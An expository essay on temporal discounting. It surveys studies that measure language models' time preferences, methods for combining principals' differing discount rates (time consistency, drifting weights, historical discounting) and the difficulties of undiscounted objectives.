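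Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed their competence test, which required a model to value money less the longer the delay and to prefer some money to none. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2 failed because they sometimes chose $0 now over a positive sum later. The three that passed all discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment. The formula fitted the two GPT models almost perfectly but explained only 57% of the variation in Gemini's answers, so Gemini's k is a poor measure of how steeply it discounts.

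Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model would choose half the time. If that sum is $2,000 at 24 months, for example, money 24 months away has a weight of 0.5. The weights for all the delays form a discount curve. GPT-4o's curve closely followed a hyperbola, while an exponential curve, which assumes a constant yearly discount rate, fitted poorly. Across the models they tested, hyperbolic fits improved as models got larger, while exponential fits got worse. They left models with inconsistent curves out of the main analysis.

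The hyperbolic shape of larger models' discounting does not by itself support the conclusion that they place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbola flattens out at long delays, but the discount rate k can still be large. People discount hyperbolically too, and many of them are impatient.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Their prompt asked the model to choose, for a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the later sum in small steps, up to $250 for the five-year delay. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options half the time. For each model, they found the constant yearly interest rate that best matched its choices.

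The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's rate was 4.9%, Claude 4.5 Opus's was 5.3% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's was 11.3%. At 3.8%, a model prefers a sum in one year to $100 now if the later sum is at least about $104, and at 11.4% the later sum must be about $112. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models were mostly more patient than their older ones, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview was less patient than any earlier Google model in the test. It was especially impatient over one month, so Fish and colleagues suggest that it may have counted the hassle of waiting for a small gain.

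They also scored how well a constant discount rate described each model's choices. Fifteen of the 16 models scored at least 0.80 out of 1, and newer models tended to score higher. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.98.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people, with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The answers are used to estimate k, the discount rate per day of delay in the hyperbolic formula. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a k of 0.0025. The larger Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model all had a k of 0.0016. The comparison group of people had a k of about 0.013, so they discounted roughly five to eight times as steeply as the models.

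Earlier researchers had given the questionnaire to heroin users, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues also told the two Qwen models to answer as a heroin user. The discount rate k rose to 0.0041 for the smaller model and 0.0025 for the larger one, both still well below the comparison group's.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies that compared models with people tested different generations of models. Ross and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested later ones. Newer models may discount the future less, but the studies also used different questions and comparison groups.

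People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. The people in Ross and colleagues' comparison made choices about $1,000, while the 27-item questionnaire offers less than $100 and waits of about six months at most. A model with the same discount rate k in both tests could look impatient next to one group and patient next to the other. Neither study gave its models the other's test, so the published results do not show how much of the change comes from the models.

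The questionnaire's 27 fixed questions also allow only a limited number of scores, which may be why three quite different models got exactly the same k and the same consistency score, 93%.

The tests also differ in whom the money is for. With a k of 0.0016, $100 now is worth as much as $158 in a year. In Fish and colleagues' test, the Claude models treated $100 now as worth only about $105 to $112 in a year, depending on the version. The test's prompt made the model an agent for a user, and a sensible agent would consider what the user could earn elsewhere. If a savings account pays 4%, $100 now is better than $103 next year for any user, patient or impatient, since the user can save the $100 and have $104.

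The yearly rates from this test are therefore closer to a consumption discount rate, r, than to a pure rate of time preference, δ. A model could answer 5% whether it gave everyone's welfare equal weight at every date or gave little weight to the welfare of later people.

### How stable are the answers?

A model's discount rate is useful for prediction only if it stays stable when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Fish and colleagues tested six models by adding a name for the user to the prompt, drawn from 36 names that Americans associate with different genders and races. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the rates. The names had no significant effect overall, although Gemini 3 Pro Preview treated men and women differently.

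A model's choices can also look patient because it fails to account for a deadline. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also gave a deadline of one to five years, after which the outcome would no longer count. Only the six-month option pays out in time, so a model that accounts for the deadline should always choose it. Qwen3-4B picked the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time.

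The model's answer depended heavily on the order in which the prompt listed the two options, and changing the size of the later sum made almost no difference, so the result did not come from a close choice between two attractive options. Without a deadline, the same model gave stable answers when the order changed. A researcher who ran only that version would have concluded that the model had a clear time preference.

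Of the 30 models in this experiment, only leading commercial ones reached 95% to 100%, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines.

Reasoning before answering does not fix the problem for small models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning at length made Qwen3-4B's choices more consistent on standard tests of rationality. But when they varied the delay and the extra money for waiting, the extra money needed for the model to choose waiting fell as the delay grew. No ordinary discount function fits this pattern, which is like a person needing 10% more to wait a month but only 5% more to wait a year. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the amount rose with the delay, though the model discounted little over short delays.

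Rios-Sialer and colleagues also got mixed results from reasoning, which made the smaller Qwen model more biased towards immediate rewards and the larger one more patient. The two studies used nearly identical variants of Qwen3-4B, but the questionnaire, the deadline test and the waiting test gave three incompatible results. The k of 0.0025 is best read as a summary of the model's answers to 27 questions.

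### Changing a model's time preference

The simplest way to try to make a model more patient is to ask. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then gave them lists of choices between sooner and later payments of about 20 cents. The model had to reply with only the number of the question at which it would switch to the later payment. The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the instruction could change the result by at most 0.33.

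Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o discounted the future more when prompted to be future-oriented. Some models gave the same answer every time, while other models' answers varied almost at random.

The two responsive models' answers also changed with the role in the prompt. The models were more patient as a finance minister and less patient as a person living through a national disaster. Telling them they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference. Both leaned towards the future when the prompt told them to act as an AI.

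The upper limit of 0.95 matches a choice between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. Someone who valued those equally would value money a year away at only about 51% of the same amount now. If the scale works this way, the test cannot distinguish a mildly impatient model from one that barely discounts.

Models seem to follow a stated number better than a request to adopt an attitude. Fish and colleagues repeated their test with a sentence stating the annual interest rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%. The 15 models they tested this way, including GPT-4o, made the right choice 94% to 100% of the time. Part of the gap between the two results may come from the format, because Fish and colleagues asked models to explain their reasoning while Mazyaki and colleagues allowed only a number. Still, a developer who wants a model to use a particular discount rate for a flood plan has good reason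 to state the rate in the instructions.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried changing the model internally. They located the parts of Qwen3-4B that most affect its choices between dates, mainly in its middle and later layers (layers are the successive stages of calculation that turn a prompt into an answer). The model's internal activity ordered deadlines from seconds to centuries. This ordering became a split between the sooner option and the later one around the point where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

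They then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity in one of those layers as the model ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern pushed the model the other way. When the model wrote freely, its text shifted from urgent problems to strategic planning. Adding the pattern more strongly made the writing worse. They argue that developers should control time preference explicitly rather than let it emerge from training. Their deadline experiment supports this, since the model could represent a five-year limit internally without the limit affecting its choice. They found the relevant layers in only one small model, so the method may not carry over to larger ones.

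### How patient is a patient model?

A model with a k of 0.0016 per day is more patient than the people it was compared with, but those people were very impatient. In the hyperbolic formula, a sum loses half its value when kD = 1, where D is the delay in days. That takes 625 days, or about 1.7 years, for the model and 77 days for the people, whose k was 0.013.

The table extends the measured values to a century, far beyond anything the tests covered. The yearly rates use continuous compounding.

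| Discounting | Weight after 1 year | After 5 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.0016 a day (Qwen3-8B, Claude, Gemini) | 63% | 26% | 1.7% |
| k = 0.0025 a day (Qwen3-4B) | 52% | 18% | 1.1% |
| k = 0.013 a day (people) | 17% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 3.8% a year (GPT-5 mini) | 96% | 83% | 2.2% |
| 5.3% a year (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 95% | 77% | 0.5% |
| 11.4% a year (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 89% | 57% | 0.001% |

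At every rate in the table, a benefit a century away has less than 3% of the weight of the same benefit today. A planner who applied any of these rates to welfare would give later people much less weight than Nordhaus did, since his δ of 1.5% keeps 22% of the weight after a century. Nothing in the tests suggests that a model would apply these rates to welfare. The figures show what would happen if someone copied a model's answers about money into an objective that measures welfare.

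The extrapolation also depends on the shape of the discount curve, which the data barely constrain. GPT-5's 4.9% rate implies that a sum five years away has 78% of its value today. If the discounting is exponential, the weight after a century is 0.7%, but a hyperbolic curve through the same five-year point gives 15%. Fish and colleagues fitted a constant rate, while Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbola suited GPT-4o much better. The choice of curve matters little for a savings decision, but it changes the weight a flood plan gives to benefits a century away by a factor of about 20.

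### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments tests how a model weighs the welfare of people who are not yet born. The model chooses between payments to itself, in whatever role the prompt gives it, or between payments to a single user. Three of the four main tests cover delays of five years or less. The fourth, by Ross and colleagues, runs to 50 years, but it still offers $1,000 to a single recipient, who might reasonably doubt that they would live to collect it.

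We also can't infer how a language model values future people from its answers about money. A model trained on both finance textbooks and Parfit might treat these as separate questions, as Broome does, or it might use the same discount rate for both.

Tests of how models value time do not show whether they discount the future. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money models accept on a user's behalf for an hour's delay. That amount is a price for waiting and does not measure how much weight models give to later benefits.

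Researchers could adapt a method that Mazeika and colleagues used in a separate experiment. They had models compare numbers of lives in different countries and calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to a life in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, even though it may deny such a ranking when asked directly. Replacing countries with dates would give a discount rate on lives. This would be more informative than asking a model whether future generations matter, since its direct answer can differ from its choices.

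Such a test could ask a model to choose between a programme that saves 100 lives this year and one that saves N lives in a hundred years, and raise N until the model switches. The prompt would have to say that both results are certain and that the people would live equally long and well, so that a preference for the present could not reflect doubt about the forecast. A model that weighs everyone equally would switch just above 100. With a δ of 1% it would switch at about 270, and if it discounted lives at the 5.3% that Claude 4.5 Opus applies to money, at about 20,000. These answers are far enough apart that even a noisy test could distinguish them.

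Even a clear result would only describe the model's answers. Ross and colleagues point out that their experiments assume a model would act the way it answers, but a language model that manages a budget over many steps may not apply the discount rate it gives in a single reply. Researchers could test this by having the model manage a simulated fish stock, instructing it to look after everyone who will ever depend on the fish, and measuring how many fish it leaves.

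## Which discount rate should an AI use when the people it serves disagree?

Suppose the forest program works for two towns that share the forest's benefits equally. One town discounts those benefits with a γ of 0.99 a year, and the other with 0.95. A benefit a century away keeps 37% of its weight for the patient town and 0.6% for the impatient one. The program needs a single plan, because it can't fell a tree for one town and leave it standing for the other.

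If the program settles the disagreement by taking an average, one kind of average makes it reject projects that both towns want, and another makes it abandon its own plans.

### Plans that survive replanning

A planner is time-consistent if the plan it judges best today still looks best when it is time to carry out the later steps. People are often inconsistent in this sense. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day.

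In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that if the weight of a benefit depends only on how far away it is, a planner is time-consistent only if it discounts at a constant rate. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, give a short proof. Write f(t) for the weight of a benefit t years away, with f(0) = 1. Today, a benefit in year 30 counts f(30)/f(10) times as much as one in year 10. When year 10 arrives, those benefits are 20 years and 0 years away, so the ratio is f(20). The planner keeps its ranking only if

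f(30) = f(10) · f(20)

The condition f(s + t) = f(s) · f(t) must hold for every pair of delays s and t, so the weight must shrink by the same factor every year, which gives f(t) = γᵗ. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1% fails this condition, because f(30) is 0.769 and f(10) · f(20) is 0.758.

Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to planners whose discounting changes as they get older. They are time-consistent exactly when, at every later moment, their weights on the remaining dates are their original weights multiplied by a common constant. A planner that counts everything until 2100 and nothing afterwards meets this condition, but one that always looks exactly 20 years ahead does not, because each new year brings in a date it used to ignore.

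Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent with time-inconsistent discounting can end up with nothing. In their example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. If the agent counts only the current step and the next one, waiting one more step always looks better, so it waits forever. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 on the third step. Game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same flaw, though Lattimore and Hutter note that it seldom causes trouble in practice, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, do little harm.

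An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for this by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In the waiting example, it should wait if it expects its next self to collect the reward, and collect now if it expects its next self to wait. Two plans are therefore stable, one that collects on odd steps and one that collects on even steps, and they give different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter count this ambiguity as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

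Planning around later selves can also take a lot of computation. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) study an agent whose γ changes over time in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*. With γ = 0.95, the agent prefers a reward of 110 at step 4 to 100 at step 3. If its γ drops to 0.75 one step later, it prefers the 100. They prove that finding a stable plan for such an agent can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas a constant γ allows fast methods. An AI system would be in this position if its owners changed its γ from one update to the next.

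### Two ways to average

The designers could average the two towns' discount factors and use 0.97 every year. Because this factor is constant, the program will keep to its plans. But suppose a project brings a benefit of 6 now, a loss of 55 in year 50 and a benefit of 100 in year 100.

| | γ | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Patient town | 0.99 | +9.3 |
| Impatient town | 0.95 | +2.4 |
| Program | 0.97 | −1.2 |

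Both towns favor the project, the patient one because of its last benefit and the impatient one because of its first. The program rejects it, which violates the Pareto condition that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

The designers could instead average the weights that the towns give to each year. A benefit t years away then has weight (0.99ᵗ + 0.95ᵗ)/2, and the program approves every project that both towns like. But its yearly discount rate falls from 3.1% in the first year to 1.5% in year 50 and 1.1% in year 100. Today, it prefers a benefit of 102 in year 51 to one of 100 in year 50. If it averages the towns' weights again in year 50, counting years from then, it chooses the 100 instead.

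The rate falls because the impatient town gives distant years almost no weight, so the average weight on those years depends almost entirely on the patient town. Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that planners should discount the far future at the lowest rate in the group, and in 2001 he estimated a declining rate from the opinions of 2,160 economists. The effect is stronger for δ because a quarter of the economists in the 2018 survey answered zero, so the average weight across the survey would never fall below 25%, however distant the benefit.

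Brody and Hughston show that if the discount rates in a large population follow an exponential distribution, the average weight on a benefit after a delay t is 1/(1 + Lt), where L is the mean rate. An unknown hazard rate produces the same hyperbola. They accept a discount rate that falls with delay and find a constant one hard to defend when it leads a society to approve a project that pays off in 200 years but reject one that brings the same benefit in 300.

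### The procrastinator

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which replanning produces the worst possible result. Each day an agent can work or play. Play is worth 0.5, discounted with γ = 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work is worth 0.3, discounted with γ = 0.9, because its benefits last. The agent values a plan by the sum of its discounted rewards from work and play.

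| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, but tomorrow the agent faces the same table. If it recalculates the values each day, it always chooses to play that day and start work the next. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, it has to remember that it has already had its day of play.

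Pitis proves that the problem is general. He asks for a way to combine the preferences of several principals that meets four requirements:

1. Each principal's preferences and the combined preferences are coherent. They satisfy the first four axioms of his earlier paper on discounting, which cover contradictions, transitivity and gambles.
2. The combined preferences are time-consistent, as each principal's are.
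3. If every principal is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
4. The method works for any principals, however much they disagree, and each of them makes some difference to the result.

No method satisfies all four if the combined preferences may depend only on the current situation and not on what happened before.

By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, requirements 1 and 3 imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the principals' values, with fixed weights. Suppose the second principal finds two options that start tomorrow equally good, while the first prefers one of them by an amount D. The value of this difference to the combination today can be calculated in two ways. Discounting at the first principal's rate and then weighting gives w₁ · γ₁ · D, where w₁ is the first principal's weight and γ₁ its discount factor. Weighting first and then applying the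 combination's own discount factor, γ, gives γ · w₁ · D. Time consistency makes the two equal, so γ = γ₁. Swapping the principals gives γ = γ₂, so the method works only if both principals have the same discount factor.

### Letting the weights drift

Pitis proves that letting the principals' weights depend on the past can solve this problem. After each step, the program multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's own γ. The procrastinator starts with a weight of 1 on play and 1 on work. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working.

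This method needs little memory, because the program has to store only one extra number for each principal rather than a full history.

Adding up people's discounted utilities creates a serious ethical problem, because the most patient people gain more and more influence over time. Suppose an AI serves two towns with equal initial weight, one with a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.99 and the other with γ = 0.95. The patient town's relative weight grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95 every year, so after a century it has (0.99/0.95)¹⁰⁰, or about 62 times, as much weight as the impatient one. After only 56 years, the AI does what the patient town wants even when the impatient town has ten times as much at stake.

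Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, work out what such an agent does. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. An expansion would cost each of them $1 million once and then earn each of them $6 million a year. Alice's γ is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these discounted values, in millions of dollars:

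| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. The largest sum comes from waiting exactly two years, so the agent has to keep track of how many years have passed. If it lost track and started again with equal weights, it would wait two more years each time and never expand.

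Bahmani and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general when an agent maximises the sum of its principals' discounted rewards. The agent compromises for a limited number of steps, then does whatever the most patient principal wants, and the others' preferences only break ties. The compromise lasts longer when the discount factors are close together. In one example, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it can last 762 steps. Their algorithm finds the best plan quickly unless two factors are extremely close. Finding the best plan that uses no memory is a hard problem, and that plan gives a worse result.

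The drifting weights have a natural interpretation if γ stands for a chance of survival. Suppose two forecasters disagree about a danger, one putting the yearly chance of survival at 99% and the other at 95%, and a planner gives them equal credence. After a century without disaster, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 62 to 1, by the same arithmetic that shifts the weights. But the towns disagree about preferences, so a century of waiting is no evidence that the impatient town was wrong to be impatient, even though it loses its influence.

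The drift also has different consequences when each town has its own benefits from the forest, such as walks and timber income. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, treats common and private consumption as separate cases. Suppose the program adds up each town's own benefits, discounted with the γ that its residents chose in the first year. A hundred years later, a walk by someone from the impatient town counts 1/62 as much as the same walk by someone from the patient town. Neither walker chose a discount factor, but one counts for less because their great-grandparents were more impatient.

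### Historical discounting

Pitis doesn't recommend the drifting weights for long horizons. If a plan must stay the same forever, it follows only the preferences of whoever is there at the first step. He argues that people today shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

He also considers the opposite objective, which counts every moment in the long run equally. In the procrastinator's case, this leads to working every day. But one day of play at the start would make the first decision maker better off and hurt nobody, so this objective violates the Pareto condition. He cites the economist Graciela Chichilnisky's criterion, which gives weight to both the early generations and the endless future, as a similar attempt at compromise.

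His first compromise lets a decision maker commit the agent for a fixed number of steps, N, after which the weights return to their starting values. The procrastinator would then play once every N days. His preferred solution, which he calls historical discounting, makes old preferences fade gradually. At each step the program updates the weight of each principal as follows:

new weight = η · (old weight · γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) · (weight under current preferences)

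Here γᵢ is principal i's discount factor, γ is the program's own, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the past counts. With η = 1, the weights drift as before and the plan never changes. With η = 0, the program starts over at every step, as the procrastinator did.

To test it, Pitis lets the agent's tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops valuing ordinary play and starts to value occasional play, which has a γ of 0.9 and is worth 0.5, but only after a long enough break. Work keeps its value. The last column gives each plan's value to the agent at the first step.

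| η | Best plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play 5 steps, then play every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Play 5 steps, then play every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play 3 steps, then play every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work 23 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
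| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the first decision maker loses 3% of the best possible value, and the agent follows its later tastes after 15 steps. At η = 0.98, the loss is less than 0.1%, but the later decision makers wait more than three times as long. The table shows the first decision maker's loss but not how the later ones value the plans.

The first decision maker loses so little because it hardly cares about what happens later. With γ = 0.9, the rewards after step 50 have only 0.5% of the total weight. With γ = 0.99 they would have 60%, and giving way after 50 steps could be a serious loss. Historical discounting can therefore be much worse for a first generation that cares about the distant future and has reason to fear that its successors won't.

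The result also depends on the program's own discount factor γ, which the theorem doesn't determine. If the forest program's designers set γ to the patient town's 0.99 and η to 0.99 as well, the patient town's weight levels off at five times the impatient town's, instead of reaching 62 times after a century. If they set γ to 0.95, the ratio is about 29 after a century and keeps growing. Pitis calls the choice a normative question, leaves it open, and warns against accepting a setting just because it seems to work.

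### What economists have tried

Economists had met the same conflict in group decisions. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that when people with different discount rates must share one stream of consumption, every method of combining their preferences that respects the Pareto condition is either time-inconsistent or a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences decide. Adding up everyone's utility always produces a present bias, an extra preference for immediate benefits. Voting doesn't help, because a majority can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

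Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked volunteers to act as social planners who choose for others. About three-quarters showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Roughly a third chose as if they added up the others' utilities, and the rest also cared to some degree about how utility was distributed.

*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2015) distinguishes time consistency from time invariance. Time consistency means that the plan that is best today stays best. Time invariance means that the group would make the same choices if the whole problem moved to a later date. One person with a constant rate always has both, but a group can have the first without the second. The towns could agree today to weigh each other equally in 2026 and 62 to 1 in 2126, and that plan would stay best. But a new pair of towns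 with the same views in 2126 would start with equal weights, so the plan depends on the year of the agreement. A plan with drifting weights is therefore time consistent but not time invariant, as is any plan that passes Lattimore and Hutter's test without a constant rate.

Another option is to count every generation's own preferences, as Feng and Ke (2018) do in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*. Their planner must follow these preferences only when everyone in every generation agrees. A constant discount rate can meet this condition without ignoring anybody, but if the horizon is long enough, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual.

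A simple case shows why. Suppose people in every year discount the forest's benefits with γ = 0.99 and don't care about years before their own. The planner's weight on year T then has two parts. One comes from people of earlier years, and is 0.99 times the planner's weight on the year before. The other is the say of the people who first count in year T. If the planner uses a constant discount factor γₛ, the second part is

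γₛᵀ⁻¹ · (γₛ − 0.99)

This is positive only if γₛ is above 0.99, so a planner that copies the people's own γ of 0.99 gives no weight to the preferences of anyone after the first year.

However, such a planner can overrule everyone alive. Suppose the program uses an annual discount factor of 0.995 and can provide a benefit of 100 now or 150 in 60 years. The later benefit is worth 82 to the patient town and 7 to the impatient one, so both want the 100 now. At the program's discount factor, the later benefit is worth 111, so the program waits. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the living have the right to decide for people 60 years from now.

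*Social discount rate* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2020) weakens the Pareto condition instead. Under a condition called consensus Pareto and a requirement to treat people alike, society picks its rate by a version of the median. If three people want 0.5%, 1% and 5%, the middle rate is 1%. This rate is constant, so society has no reason to revise its plans just because time has passed, and no one can pull the rate towards their own view by exaggerating. But it would also stay at 1% if the third person wanted 20%, so the strength of that person's view doesn't matter.

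Millner has separately modelled planners who respect one another's views, in the sense that each admits its own judgement about time preference may change. These planners can disagree about the near future, but they all use the same discount rate for the distant future. For example, if each town thinks there's a 10% chance every year that it will adopt the other's γ, both discount with a γ of about 0.972 in the long run. The patient town then gives a benefit a century away a weight of 6.2%, and the impatient town gives it 5.0%, so the gap between them shrinks from a factor of 62 to a factor of 1.2.

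This way out requires real doubt about how much later welfare counts. Someone who is certain that it counts equally, as Ramsey was, has no reason to take part. The patient town also gives up more than the impatient one might expect, since its weight on that benefit falls from 37% to 6%.

### What disagreement does to the price of carbon

The choice of average has a large effect on climate policy. In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) estimated that effect from a survey of 79,273 people in 76 countries. The social cost of carbon is the total damage over time from emitting one more tonne, discounted to today.

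One study gave each respondent a δ and an η, and ran the same climate-economy model once for each person. The average cost was $30.5 per tonne of carbon, or about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Averaging people's preferences first and running the model once gave a cost of only $5.4 per tonne of carbon, so disagreement alone made the estimate 5.6 times as high.

A patient minority pulls the average up, because estimates have no upper limit but can't fall below zero. The median estimate was $7, and about 77% of respondents had estimates below the average. A carbon tax set at the average would therefore be higher than most people's discount rates support. Weighting countries by income raised the average to $43, and giving more weight to people in poor countries raised it to $55.

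The factor of 5.6 is uncertain, ranging from 2.7 to 195 under different assumptions. The highest value came from a version in which warming brings benefits at first and damage later, so a planner with average preferences gives most weight to the benefits.

The survey asked people detailed questions about choosing between money today and money a year later, and a general question about giving something up now for a later gain. Like the tests on language models, it therefore measures patience about one's own benefits. Dong and colleagues rescaled the answers to match the range of δ and η that economists gave in the earlier expert survey.

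### One rate for welfare

For the two towns, the rules give very different weights to a benefit a century away.

| Rule | Weight after 100 years | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One γ of 0.97 | 4.8% | Rejects some projects that both towns want |
| Average weight, recalculated every year | 19% | The program abandons its own plans |
| Average weight, fixed in the first year | 19% | The first residents decide for good |
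| Each town has a 10% yearly chance of changing its mind | 5–6% | Helps only if both towns have doubts |
| A γ above the patient town's | More than 37% | Can overrule everyone alive |

Historical discounting lies between the second and third rows, and η decides how close it comes to each.

The rules all treat a town's γ as a preference to respect. Pitis raises the possibility, which he leaves for later work, that there is a correct time preference everybody ought to use. If there is one, designers can apply it to every principal, which removes the conflict by making all the discount factors equal. This would override what some principals say they want.

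That is easier to defend for the welfare of later people than for a principal's own money. If Ramsey, Pigou and Parfit are right, a town's impatience gives it no authority to decide how much people not yet born should count. The designers of the forest program could therefore use one γ for everyone's welfare, set by a hazard rate they can defend. They could still respect each town's impatience in choosing when its present residents receive their own share of the timber income.

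The same conflict arises within that share, but on a smaller scale. Over twenty years, the weights shift toward the patient town by a factor of only 2.3, and most of the people affected are the ones who chose the rates.

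## Is an objective with no discounting well defined?

Designers who agree with Ramsey that welfare counts equally no matter when people live could set γ to 1. If the objective has an end date, the total is an ordinary sum and every policy gets a score. Without an end date, totals can be infinite, and there may be no best policy even when every total is finite.

### A fixed end date

In Clark's fishery, the stock grows fastest at half of K, where K is the most fish the sea can hold. Suppose the designers set γ = 1 and count only the catch from the first 100 years. The total catch equals the starting stock plus all growth, minus the stock left at the end. The best plan therefore holds the stock at half of K for the century and catches every remaining fish on the last day. That final catch equals 67 years of fishing at the maximum sustainable rate.

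Ending the plan at year 100 gives people in year 99 full weight and people in year 101 none, so the choice of end date is the ethical choice. Moving it to year 1,000 only changes when the fish disappear. The designers could instead add a reward for each tonne left at the end. If a leftover tonne is worth less than a caught one, the plan still empties the sea, and if it is worth more, the fish survive. The value the designers set for a leftover tonne would then determine how much people after year 100 matter.

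### Waiting forever

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives an example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* where every total reward is finite but no policy is best. An agent can collect a reward once, and the reward at step k is (k−1)/k. It is 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2 and 99/100 at step 100. A planner that looks only one step ahead fails with a similar growing reward, but the agent here looks ahead without limit.

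If the agent lives for m steps, it should collect at step m. If it lives forever, collecting at any step is worse than collecting one step later. An agent that follows this reasoning waits forever and gets 0, although it could have collected a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop waiting. At γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 are tied as the best time to collect, and at γ = 0.9999, steps 100 and 101 are. The best waiting time is about 1/√(1−γ) steps, so it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

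*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a second example, in which an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. Each day of holiday is worth 1 and each day of work is worth 0. An agent that lives 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100, and one that lives 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. Longer-lived agents spend a smaller share of their lives working, but they work for longer before their holiday starts. An agent that lives forever never starts its holiday and gets nothing. It would do much better by repeatedly working for two days and resting for four. Planners who save almost everything for richer descendants face a similar problem.

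*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that an optimal policy exists in every environment if the weights on future rewards add up to a finite number, rewards have upper and lower limits, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Setting γ = 1 with no end date breaks the first condition, so an optimal policy may still exist but is no longer guaranteed.

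### Three ways to rank endless rewards

Suppose a planner must choose between two paths. Path X gives a reward of 1 at each of the first 100 steps and 0.5 at every step after that. Path Y gives 0 at each of the first 100 steps and 0.51 at every step after that. If the steps are years, people in the first century get nothing under Y, and everyone after them is 2% better off than under X. Without discounting, both totals are infinite, so the planner needs another way to compare the paths.

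The average-reward criterion compares the mean reward per step over the first T steps as T grows without limit. This mean approaches 0.5 for X and 0.51 for Y.

The overtaking criterion, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker used in 1965 to compare growth plans, ranks one path above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Y is 100 behind after 100 steps, but then gains 0.01 per step on the other path, so it draws level at step 10,100 and leads from then on.

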